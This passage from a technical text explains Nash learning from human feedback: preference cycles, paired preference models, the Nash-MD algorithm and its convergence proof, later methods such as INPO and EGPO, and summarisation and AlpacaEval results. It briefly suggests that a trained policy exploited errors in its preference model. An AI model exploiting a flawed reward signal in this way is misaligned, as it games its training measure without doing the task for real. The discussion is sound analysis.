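Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, measured C in PairRM, an openly available preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 triples of summaries. Each triple had one summary from each of three policies trained against PairRM. The median size of C was 0.96, about the same as in the 73% example. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's preferences by an average of 0.384 in log-odds, or 3.1 percentage points. Only 1.4% of the triples were cyclic.

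Few cycles appeared because PairRM's preferences were usually strong. Its log-odds averaged about 3 in absolute value, or a 95% preference, so a departure of 0.4 from Bradley-Terry rarely changed the winner. Because PairRM gives a fixed output for each pair, noise in individual labels cannot explain these departures. They may still be model errors, since Ahmed and colleagues did not check whether people's preferences over the same summaries depart from Bradley-Terry in the same way.

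Comparable data from human annotators are scarce, largely because of how developers collect them. AlpacaEval's human labels cover about 650 questions with two responses each, so they contain no triples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses, and one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. Rankings of the same responses by many people could reveal cycles in the population, but developers usually pay for more prompts instead of more labels per prompt.

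The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, gives indirect evidence. Chawla and colleagues describe the choices people made in it with three rankings, weighted 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the most weight mostly favors sparing children and pregnant women, while the next favors sparing doctors and executives at their expense. People therefore hold conflicting rankings, which a population cycle requires if each person is consistent. How often such cycles occur among responses to ordinary prompts is unknown.

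### What rare cycles mean for Nash methods

Low cycle rates weaken the most common argument for Nash learning. Five responses make ten triples, so if 1.4% of triples are cyclic, at most 14% of prompts with five responses contain a cycle. A cycle leads the Nash policy to mix answers only when it is among the best responses, and even fewer prompts have such a cycle.

The margins within a cycle also matter. In a three-way cycle with 55% majorities, a policy that always gives one response wins 45% of comparisons against its strongest opponent, while the Nash mixture wins 50%. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that cycles are most common among similarly good responses, where the margins, and hence the gain from mixing, are often small. Optimisation may make cycles more frequent by concentrating the policy on such responses, so a developer should repeat the test on samples from the trained policy.

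Scores can fail even when preferences contain no cycle, as with the red and blue answers, and this is the better reason to use a preference model. The second and third steps of the test check for such failures. If the residuals are no larger than in simulated data and the highest-scoring response is nearly always the majority's choice, a reward model is probably good enough.

### Training on pairs

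A paired-input model reads the prompt and both responses together and returns one number h(x, y, y'). The predicted preference is σ(h), and training minimises the average of

loss = −t log σ(h) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(h)),

where t is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. This is the same cross-entropy loss as for a reward model, except that h need not be a difference between two scores.

The target t can also be a soft label, such as the share of labellers who preferred y or the probability that an AI judge gives. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals t. Training on the share gives the same average gradient as training on the individual votes, so soft labels add information only if they replace a single vote or a majority decision. In a related task, Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models and found that using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no choices raised the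 rank correlation with human votes from 84.4% to 85.4%.

Reading the pair in a fixed order lets position bias in. Shuffling the training examples reduces it but does not make the predictions for the two orders add up to 1. Ahmed and colleagues guarantee this for PairRM by running both orders and taking half the difference:

L(y, y') = ½ [h(x, y, y') − h(x, y', y)].

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of L, so σ(L(y, y')) + σ(L(y', y)) = 1. If a model gives y an 80% chance when y comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, averaging the log-odds gives a combined prediction of 62%. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it cannot help when the model's predictions don't reflect response quality, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

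A language model can judge responses without preference training. The developer asks it which of two responses is better and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers. Munos and colleagues start with such a prompt, then fine-tune the model on human labels. On a dataset of summaries with 92,820 training comparisons, their 3-billion-parameter preference model reached a peak test accuracy of about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

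This gain is not evidence of cycles, because reading two summaries side by side can also make an omitted fact easier to detect. Accuracy is also a poor test of the Bradley-Terry assumption. It depends only on which response gets the higher probability, so scores that predict 66%, 66% and 80% are as accurate as the true probabilities, which are 73% for every pair. Held-out cross-entropy would differ, but only by about 0.01 in this example.

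### Representing cycles without reading every pair

Comparing K responses takes K passes through a reward model but K(K − 1)/2 pairs for a preference model, and twice as many passes if it reads both orders. Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that a response with vector (a, b) beats one with vector (c, d) are

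L = ad − bc.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of L, so the model is antisymmetric by construction. With A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), the formula gives L = 1 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The first response in each pair therefore wins with a probability of 73%, and the preferences form a cycle. Ordinary scores are the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), so that L is the difference between the two values of r. Larger models sum several of these two-dimensional terms, and with enough terms they can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds for a finite set of responses.

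| Model | Passes for all comparisons among 16 responses | Can represent a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 16 | No |
| Paired input, both orders | 240 | Yes |
| Vector for each response | 16 | Yes |

Each pass of a paired-input model is also longer, because it contains two responses. The vector model processes the two responses separately, so it may miss details that matter only in comparison. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that it is more accurate than Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, a common test of reward models.

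Training rarely needs the full table, and developers have found ways to use pairwise judges with less computation. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a version of the model that ranks its own responses to open-ended prompts through pairwise comparisons guided by written criteria. For Nemotron 3 Nano, also from 2025, NVIDIA arranged the responses to each prompt in a circle and compared each one only with its neighbours, which takes K comparisons for K responses. Both companies turned the judgements into a reward for each response, so neither use amounts to training for a Nash policy. In 2026, however, Ahmed and colleagues used PairRM in a Nash-style game with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

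### Dependence on the training comparisons

Munos and colleagues argue that another advantage of a preference model is that its ideal predictions do not depend on which responses the labellers compared. For any pair in the data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true share of people who prefer y to y'. Showing that pair more often increases its weight in the loss but does not change the best prediction.

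The first section showed that fitted scores can depend on which pairs labellers skip. Even when labellers compare every pair, the scores can depend on how often they compare each one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 73%. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If they compare each pair containing B twice as often as they compare A with C, the scores become 0.23 for A, 0 for B and −0.23 for C. A's score rises because its wins over B carry more weight, even though people's preferences have not changed.

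The general proof uses the match between fitted scores and average win rates described in the previous section. If the scores mispredict how often y beats y', making y' more common changes y's true and predicted average win rates by different amounts, so the old scores no longer fit. This matters when developers alternate between training the policy and collecting labels on its new responses. Munos and colleagues expect that developers can extend an existing preference model with the new labels, but have to learn a reward model afresh.

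As they acknowledge, the guarantee weakens with finite data or an imperfect model, because predictions are better where there are more comparisons. A preference model also has more to learn than a reward model, since 16 responses have 120 pairwise preferences but only 15 independent score gaps. With ten labels on each pair and preferences close to even, estimating each pair separately gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, pooling all 1,200 labels cuts that to about 6 points.

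Neural networks share information between similar prompts and responses, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, the average departure from Bradley-Terry in PairRM was only 3 points. With so few labels, a reward model whose assumptions are slightly wrong can predict people's preferences better than a preference model that could in principle represent them exactly.

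## Computing the Nash policy with Nash-MD

For a game with three responses, a little algebra is enough to compute the Nash policy from a table of preferences. A language model can produce far too many texts for that, so training has to approach the Nash policy gradually by adjusting a network's weights. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD for this purpose in 2023. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that, when applied to probabilities, multiply each one by a factor that depends on its payoff.

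### The game with a KL penalty

Nash-MD solves a version of the preference game in which both players pay for moving away from the reference policy μ. Munos and colleagues define the penalised win rate as

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ).

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" gives two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be more accurate on responses that μ tends to produce, and μ may be a policy that developers already know to be safe. The penalised win rates of two policies against each other still add up to 1, so every policy scores 1/2 against itself.

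The penalty also makes the Nash policy unique. Without it, a game can have many solutions. If people are exactly indifferent between two answers, for example, every mixture of the two is a Nash policy. With the penalty, a player who faces a fixed opponent π' has the same problem as in ordinary RLHF, except that the win rate P(y ≻ π') takes the place of the score. The best response is therefore μ with each response reweighted by exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). At the equilibrium, the policy is the best response to itself:

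π⋆(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ) / Z.

Below, π⋆ means this policy. The equation omits the prompt x because it holds for each prompt separately. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that game theorists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995.

The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, and then subtract the average of the result under π₂ from its average under π₁. The left-hand side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The right-hand side becomes 1/τ times

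P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.

KL divergence is never negative, so both terms on the left are zero and the two policies are the same.

The warm and blunt answers from the first section show what the penalty does. Suppose μ gives each answer half the time and 73% of people prefer the warm one. Against any opponent, the warm answer's win rate is 0.23 higher than the blunt one's. At τ = 0.1, the log-odds of the warm answer are 0.23/0.1 = 2.3, so π⋆ gives it 91% of the time. Score maximisation with the same τ made the odds about 22,000 to 1. The same τ restrains a policy more in the preference game because win rates cannot exceed 1, while scores have no upper limit.

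The penalty weakens the guarantee, however. A policy that always gives the warm answer beats π⋆ 52% of the time in this example. In general, π⋆ wins against a rival π' with probability at least

1/2 − τ · [KL(π' ‖ μ) − KL(π⋆ ‖ μ)].

This guarantee can be weak for long texts. If μ gives a summary a probability of e^(−50), a rival that always produces that summary has a KL divergence of 50 from μ. Even at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiment, the formula might then guarantee little more than a 10% win rate.

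### Why repeated best responses go round in circles

Repeatedly replacing the current policy with the best response to it can fail to find the equilibrium. In the cycle from the second section, y2 beats y1, y3 beats y2 and y1 beats y3, each two thirds of the time. Without a penalty, the best response to always giving y1 is always giving y2. The next policy always gives y3, and the one after that always gives y1 again. The procedure never gets closer to the Nash policy, which gives each response a third of the time.

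A small KL penalty makes the jumps smaller but doesn't stop them. With a uniform μ, τ = 0.05 and a starting policy that gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first best response gives y2 86% of the time, the second gives y3 92% of the time, and the third gives y1 93% of the time. Near the equilibrium, the circling in this game dies out only if τ is above about 0.096, and even at τ = 0.1, each round removes less than 4% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium.

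*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that repeated penalised best responses converge if the non-additive part of the preferences is small enough. Preferences are additive when the win rate is 1/2 plus a difference between two scores, P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + s(y) − s(y'). Changing the opponent would then raise or lower the win rates of all responses by the same amount, so the first best response would already be the equilibrium. The circling comes from the non-additive part, where one response's advantage over another depends on the opponent.

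The classic fix is to average the policies over all rounds. In the unpenalised loop, each response takes up a third of the rounds, so the average is the Nash policy even though no single policy is close to it. Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, makes each new policy the best response to the average of all earlier ones. That average converges to a Nash policy in any game of this kind.

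The average policy is impractical for language models. Sampling from it means drawing a past policy at random and using it to generate the whole response, so every past policy has to be kept. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and one copy for each of 10,000 updates would take up 140 TB. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive in both storage and computing time. Developers therefore need last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

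### One update, step by step

Nash-MD takes small steps and compares responses with those of one easily defined opponent. An update with step size η has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy π_t with the reference policy. The mixture is geometric, which means that it averages log-probabilities: m(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
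3. Multiply the mixture's probabilities by exp(η · P(y ≻ m)) and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is the new policy.

The third part gives the policy π that exactly maximises η · P(π ≻ m) − KL(π ‖ m). This is the familiar problem of maximising reward with a KL penalty, with the win rate against the mixture m as the reward and m as the reference policy.

Here is one update on the three-response cycle, with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1, η = 1 and the same starting policy as before:

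| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Mixture with μ | 0.576 | 0.309 | 0.115 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 0.468 | 0.577 | 0.455 |
| New policy | 0.557 | 0.333 | 0.110 |

Response y2 gains the most probability because it beats y1, which the policy gives too often. Response y3 has the lowest win rate but still becomes slightly more likely, because mixing in the uniform μ adds more probability than the reweighting removes.

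After ten such updates the policy is about (0.335, 0.440, 0.225). The probability of y2 has overshot its equilibrium value of 1/3, so the policy still circles the equilibrium, but more and more closely. After 50 updates every probability is within half a percentage point of 1/3.

Online mirror descent, an older algorithm, differs from Nash-MD only in the second part, where it compares responses with those of the current policy instead of the mixture. The difference hardly matters on this cycle. Close to the equilibrium, Nash-MD removes 9.6% of the remaining distance per update and online mirror descent removes 9.5%. The choice of opponent matters more for what Munos and colleagues could prove.

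### Why the current policy converges

Their theorem uses steps that shrink over time, η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) for update t, counting from zero. After T updates,

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The proof follows the distance from π⋆ through a single update. The mixing step pulls the policy towards μ, and its effect satisfies

KL(π⋆ ‖ m) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + ητ · [KL(π⋆ ‖ μ) − KL(m ‖ μ)].

The reweighting step satisfies

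KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ m) + η · [1/2 − P(π⋆ ≻ m)] + 2η².

When the two inequalities are combined, the terms in brackets add up to η · [1/2 − P_τ(π⋆ ≻ m)]. This cannot be positive, because π⋆ scores at least 1/2 against every policy in the penalised game. Dropping it leaves

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

and the theorem follows by induction. The brackets combine because the same mixture m appears in both. If the comparison used π_t, as online mirror descent does, this argument would break down. Munos and colleagues report that Shani and colleagues later proved last-iterate convergence for that update too, but at a speed that depends on the smallest nonzero probability that μ gives to any response. For whole texts that probability is astronomically small. The bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on it.

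The steps have to shrink because of the 2η² term. With a constant step, the inequality only guarantees that the distance eventually falls to about 2η/τ. Some of this error does occur, because Nash-MD then settles on the best response to the mixture, which is generally not π⋆. (The cycle above is an exception because it is symmetric.) Zhou and colleagues saw this in simulations with exact win rates, where Nash-MD quickly approached a fixed level of error and then stopped improving.

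The bound is also loose. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates, it is 12.5, so a typical response from π⋆ could be about 270,000 times less likely under the trained policy. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, a sharper standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, can replace 2η² with η²/8. This divides the bound by 16, to 0.8.

The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem than its constants. It treats the policy as a table in which the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, and it assumes each update uses the exact win rate of every response against the mixture. In a neural network, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Training also uses only a few sampled responses per prompt, so its win-rate estimates are noisy. Zhou and colleagues list no guarantee for Nash-MD under such noise. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*,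 Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) explain that the objective is no longer convex once a network's parameters define the policy, so convergence to the equilibrium needs further assumptions. They prove such results for other algorithms, which the next section covers.

### Nash-MD-PG and Nash-EMA

For language models, Munos and colleagues turned Nash-MD into a policy-gradient method, Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the current policy writes one response y, and the mixture of the current and reference policies writes a second response y'. The preference model compares them, and training moves the weights in the direction

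∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))].

If the bracket is positive, the update makes y more likely. Suppose y has a 73% chance of beating y', and the policy already gives y a probability e^5 times as high as μ does. At τ = 0.008 the bracket is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19, so the update makes y even more likely. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average or requiring the separate value network that PPO needs. If people can judge responses during training, their choices can replace the preference model's output, which removes the errors of a learned model.

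Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step before the opponent changes, whereas Nash-MD, the algorithm in the theorem, solves the reweighting problem exactly. Nash-MD also ties the weight of μ in the mixture to the step size, while Nash-MD-PG makes it a separate constant, α (the paper writes β). At α = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is self-play. If α = 1, the opponent is always μ, so the policy is trained toward the best response to the starting model.

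A constant α changes the solution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that if training converges, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with penalty τ/(1 − α). This penalty is 14% larger than τ at α = 0.125 and twice as large at α = 0.5. The trained policy is the best response to that mixture under the original penalty τ. So even perfect training at a constant α > 0 generally does not reach π⋆, although the error is probably small when α is small. Munos and colleagues suggest decreasing α towards zero during training but did not test this.

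Sampling from the mixture requires another approximation because its normalising constant, like Z above, is impractical to compute. Nash-MD-PG builds the opponent's response one token at a time. At each position, it averages the two models' log-probabilities with weights 1 − α and α, rescales the result and draws the next token. The resulting distribution differs from a mixture of whole responses. Suppose both models start a response with word A half the time and word B half the time. After A, their probabilities are identical. After B, one model continues with C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the token-by-token version starts with B 50% of the time, but a mixture of whole responses does so only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses whose probabilities differ between the models.

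Running two models for every token is also slow. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their tests on a 4-billion-parameter model because they expected it to take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration with the code available to them. They identified sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck.

The approximations may also affect quality. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL penalty was large. They also fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using preferences from a second trained model. Nash-MD-PG beat the reference policy about 55% of the time. A version of Nash-MD that follows the original update more closely, using a squared-error loss in place of the policy gradient, beat it about 73% of the time. The two versions came from different codebases, so the approximations may not explain the whole gap.

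Nash-EMA is inspired by fictitious play. The policy's opponent has the same architecture as the policy, and its weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights. With an averaging coefficient of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. The method stores only one extra copy of the model instead of thousands of past policies. However, a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network may not behave like a random choice among past policies. Munos and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of that mixture.

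### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on summarising text. They used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, for which OpenAI had collected human comparisons. The policy was a T5X model, which had 770 million parameters according to Calandriello and colleagues. They fine-tuned it on example summaries to get the starting model, which also served as μ. The preferences came from the 3-billion-parameter preference model described in the previous section. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008.

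The baseline was a policy trained with a similar policy-gradient method against a reward model of the same size, with τ = 0.05. The two penalties are closer in strength than they look because they use different scales. Near an even preference, a one-point change in score changes the win rate by about 0.25, so 0.05 on the score scale corresponds to roughly 0.0125 on the win-rate scale.

Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries, with 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

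| Weight of μ in the opponent (α) | Win rate over the reward-model baseline | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy with α = 0.125 also beat each of the other 13 policies tested, by 53% to 47% in the closest case. The four Nash-EMA policies won between 32% and 51% of their comparisons with the baseline.

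All the trained policies beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, so that comparison barely distinguishes them. This is a practical reason not to use a fixed, weak opponent in training, since winning nearly every comparison provides little information about how to improve the policy.

Munos and colleagues instead suggest that the policy at α = 1 did poorly because it may have overfitted to the starting model and exploited the preference model. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. The policy was trained to maximise its penalised win rate over the starting model, as measured by the preference model used in training. It reached 93.3% on that measure, while self-play reached 98.1%. If the policy had exploited the preference model, it should have scored higher than self-play. More likely, training had not come close to the best response.

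The self-play policy shows stronger signs of exploiting the preference model. Its penalised win rate over the baseline was 74.1% under the training preference model, but its win rate was only 48.9% with PaLM 2 as the judge. For α = 0.125, the figures were 76.9% and 59.8%. The training measure also rewards staying close to μ, which may explain part of both gaps. The rest could come from errors in the preference model that the policies learned to exploit.

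The margin of error also understates the uncertainty in the differences between values of α. The win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, with no obvious reason for the dip. Munos and colleagues report no repeated training runs. When Calandriello and colleagues trained each method three times on a similar task, the standard deviation of Nash-MD-PG's win rates against other methods was between 2 and 4 percentage points.

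Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. The two methods relied on learned models of unequal accuracy, and the researchers did not thoroughly tune each algorithm's settings. The result is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that Nash learning could train a language model. The policies were tiny by 2026 standards, and the judge was a model from 2023.

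The follow-up by Calandriello and colleagues, who included many of the same researchers, tuned each method separately. Nash-MD-PG now beat the reward-model baseline 72.9% of the time, but won only 37.9% of its comparisons with online IPO, which the next section explains. The comparison with the baseline was uneven because the baseline was a fixed policy chosen after 10,000 steps, while the other methods could train for up to 30,000. The researchers also chose the other methods' settings by how often PaLM 2 preferred them to that baseline. DPO trained on freshly sampled responses labeled by the same preference model beat the baseline 72.7% of the time. DPO does not aim for a Nash policy, so that aim probably explains little of Nash-MD-PG's lead over the baseline.

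## Choosing a Nash algorithm for large language models

Nash-MD is slow because it has to sample from a mixture of two models, which most later methods avoid. In these methods, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and a loss on the resulting pairs moves the policy towards the Nash policy, much as DPO's loss moves a policy towards the optimal one for a reward. The methods differ in which game they solve and what their guarantees cover. In experiments, the form of the loss and the source of the responses have mattered at least as much as the game.

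### From the game to a loss on pairs

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) shows how such a loss arises. Yuheng Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from online mirror descent, the update in the previous section that compares each response with the current policy π_t. With step size η, the new policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

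This formula is hard to use directly because computing Z is impractical and estimating P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of y against the current policy, takes many comparisons per response.

Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. For any policy π, define

h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − (1 − ητ) · log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')] − ητ · log[μ(y)/μ(y')].

Only the new policy makes h(y, y') equal η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] for every pair. One could therefore find it by least squares, drawing y and y' from π_t and minimising the average squared difference between the two sides.

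The win rates drop out as well. A judge compares y with y', and training minimises the average of

loss = (h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This loss has the same minimum as the least-squares problem. To see why, write h(y, y') = g(y) − g(y') and p(y) = P(y ≻ π_t), and expand both squares. The h² terms match, because swapping the responses changes only the sign of h. In the least-squares problem, the term linear in h is

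−2η · E[(g(y) − g(y')) · (p(y) − p(y'))] = −2η · E[g(y) · (2p(y) − 1)].

The two sides are equal because y and y' are independent and p averages 1/2 under π_t. In the pair loss, the linear term is

−η · E[(g(y) − g(y')) · (2P(y ≻ y') − 1)].

Averaging P(y ≻ y') over y' gives p(y), and averaging it over y gives 1 − p(y'), so this term also equals −2η · E[g(y) · (2p(y) − 1)]. The remaining terms do not involve π. The argument works because y' is a random draw from the opponent, so a single comparison is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the win rate.

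In the example of the warm and blunt answers, π_t and μ both give each answer half the time, 73% of people prefer the warm one, and η = 1. Each comparison between the two sets a target for the log-odds of the warm answer, which is +0.5 if it wins and −0.5 if it loses. The best fit is the average of these targets, 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23, so the new policy gives the warm answer 56% of the time. The exact update gives the same log-odds, because the warm answer wins 61.5% of comparisons with π_t and the blunt one wins 38.5%, a difference of 0.23.

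Setting η = 1/τ removes π_t from h and leaves the loss of online IPO, the method of Calandriello and colleagues. Fully minimising this loss would give the best response to the current policy, and repeated best responses can cycle. Online IPO instead takes only one gradient step before drawing new responses. Tiapkin and colleagues show that its gradients are the same as those of ordinary self-play, up to scaling and clipping. They prove that the current policy converges if τ is large enough and the batches grow during training. In their simulations, progress was uneven when τ was small.

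INPO's experiments depart from its derivation. The proof requires two independent responses per prompt, but Zhang and colleagues draw eight, use a tournament of 11 comparisons to find the best and worst, and train on those two, which are not independent. They also prove that the current policy converges, but at their setting of τ = 1/600, the bound on its KL distance from π⋆ after three updates is over two million, too large to guarantee anything in practice.

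### Which game, and which policy converges

Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap. In the game without a penalty, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opposing policy's win rate exceeds 1/2, so a gap of 0.1 means that some policy beats the current one 55% of the time.

SPO and SPPO both stand for self-play preference optimisation. SPO runs reinforcement learning with each response's win rate against other samples from the policy as the reward. SPPO estimates the same win rates and fits the policy to them with a squared loss, while Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses a cross-entropy loss. All three solve the original game, and their guarantees apply only to the average of all past policies.

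COMAL finds the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game by solving a series of penalised games. Each solution becomes the reference policy for the next game, so the starting model has less and less influence. Tiapkin and colleagues' proximal-point method keeps the reference policy μ fixed and adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent policy. This penalty stabilises each subproblem without changing the final equilibrium. In their practical version, Nash Prox, the recent policy uses a moving average of the trained weights.

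Optimistic and extragradient methods are another way to deal with circling. In self-play, ordinary mirror descent updates against the opponent's latest policy, but the opponent is updating too, so each update is one step behind. An extragradient method such as EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using those win rates. An optimistic method reuses the previous win rates for the trial step, so it needs only one measurement instead of two.

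Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle from the second section, with η = 2 and no penalty, each update of ordinary mirror descent increases the distance to the equilibrium by 1.8%. An extragradient update reduces the distance by 1.8%, and an optimistic one by 1.9%.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. OMWU, the optimistic multiplicative weights update, is optimistic mirror descent without a penalty.

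| Method | What it compares | Equilibrium | Policy that converges | Updates for a gap of δ | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Each response with samples from the current policy | Original | Average | 1/δ² | 1 |
| SPPO | Each response with samples from the current policy | Original | Average | 1/δ² | 2 |
| DNO | In theory as SPPO, in practice rated responses | Original | Average | 1/δ² | 2 |
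| INPO | Two responses from the current policy | Penalised | Average and last | 1/δ² for the average | 3 |
| ONPO | Responses with a forecast of the next opponent | Original | Sources disagree | 1/δ | 3 |
| EGPO | Responses with a trial policy | Penalised | Last | log(1/δ), or 1/δ for the original game | 3 |
| OMWU | Responses with a forecast of the next opponent | Original | Last | log(1/δ) after a burn-in | 2 |
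| COMAL | Depends on the solver for each game | Original | Last | No rate | Usually 3 |
| Proximal point | Two responses from the current policy | Penalised | Last | 1/δ to 1/δ² | 3 |
| MNPO | Responses with several opponents | Multiplayer | No comparable result | No comparable result | 2 plus the opponents |

The last column follows from each method's update rule and leaves out the judge and any value network. It overstates the memory needed by methods that train in rounds. In INPO, for example, the pairs stay fixed within a round, so a developer can compute their probabilities under π_t and μ beforehand and keep only the trained policy in memory. If training changes only small adapter layers, the model copies can also share most of their weights.

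Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that ONPO's last policy converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update. But Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, list ONPO's guarantee as covering only the average policy. Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) trains against several opponents, such as past policies or different models. The argument that a Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons relies on von Neumann's theorem for two players, so it does not automatically apply to MNPO.

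### The conditions for fast convergence

Chen and colleagues prove that OMWU converges to the original equilibrium at a linear rate. The result has three conditions:

- Some Nash policy gives every possible response a positive probability.
- The step size times the largest winning margin, measured from 1/2, is below 1/2. A step size below 1 is always small enough.
- The fast phase starts only after a burn-in, whose length depends on the game.

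The first condition almost never holds for text. If a Nash policy gives every response some probability, each response must win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. A string of gibberish that loses to every other response cannot win half. The condition also fails when one answer beats all the others, because the Nash policy then always gives that answer.

The burn-in is also long. Its bound contains the factor n²/ε⁶, where n is the number of responses and ε is the smallest equilibrium probability. For ten equally likely responses, that is already 100 million. Chen and colleagues consider their bound loose, and earlier bounds were exponentially worse.

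In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 10 and 100 responses, OMWU reached smaller gaps than the other methods, while penalised methods levelled off at an error that depends on τ. SPPO and ONPO failed to converge with ten gradient steps per subproblem. The researchers lacked the computing resources to try OMWU on a language model.

### An independent study of Direct Nash Optimization

The most detailed independent evidence on any of these methods concerns DNO. In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, described their own implementation of its practical version. Each of three rounds has the following steps:

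1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplies a sixth as a teacher answer.
2. GPT-4o rates all six from 0 to 6 in a single query.
3. A response with a rating of at least 5 forms a pair with every response rated at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough for a policy response over the teacher answer.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs and on some pairs from earlier rounds, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

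Tsai and colleagues used about 64,000 prompts in total, a third per round. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compared the policies' responses with its own. The main measure is the length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate the win rate if the responses were equally long.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
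| Llama 3.1 8B, characters | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 | 2,173 |
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B, characters | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 | 1,465 |

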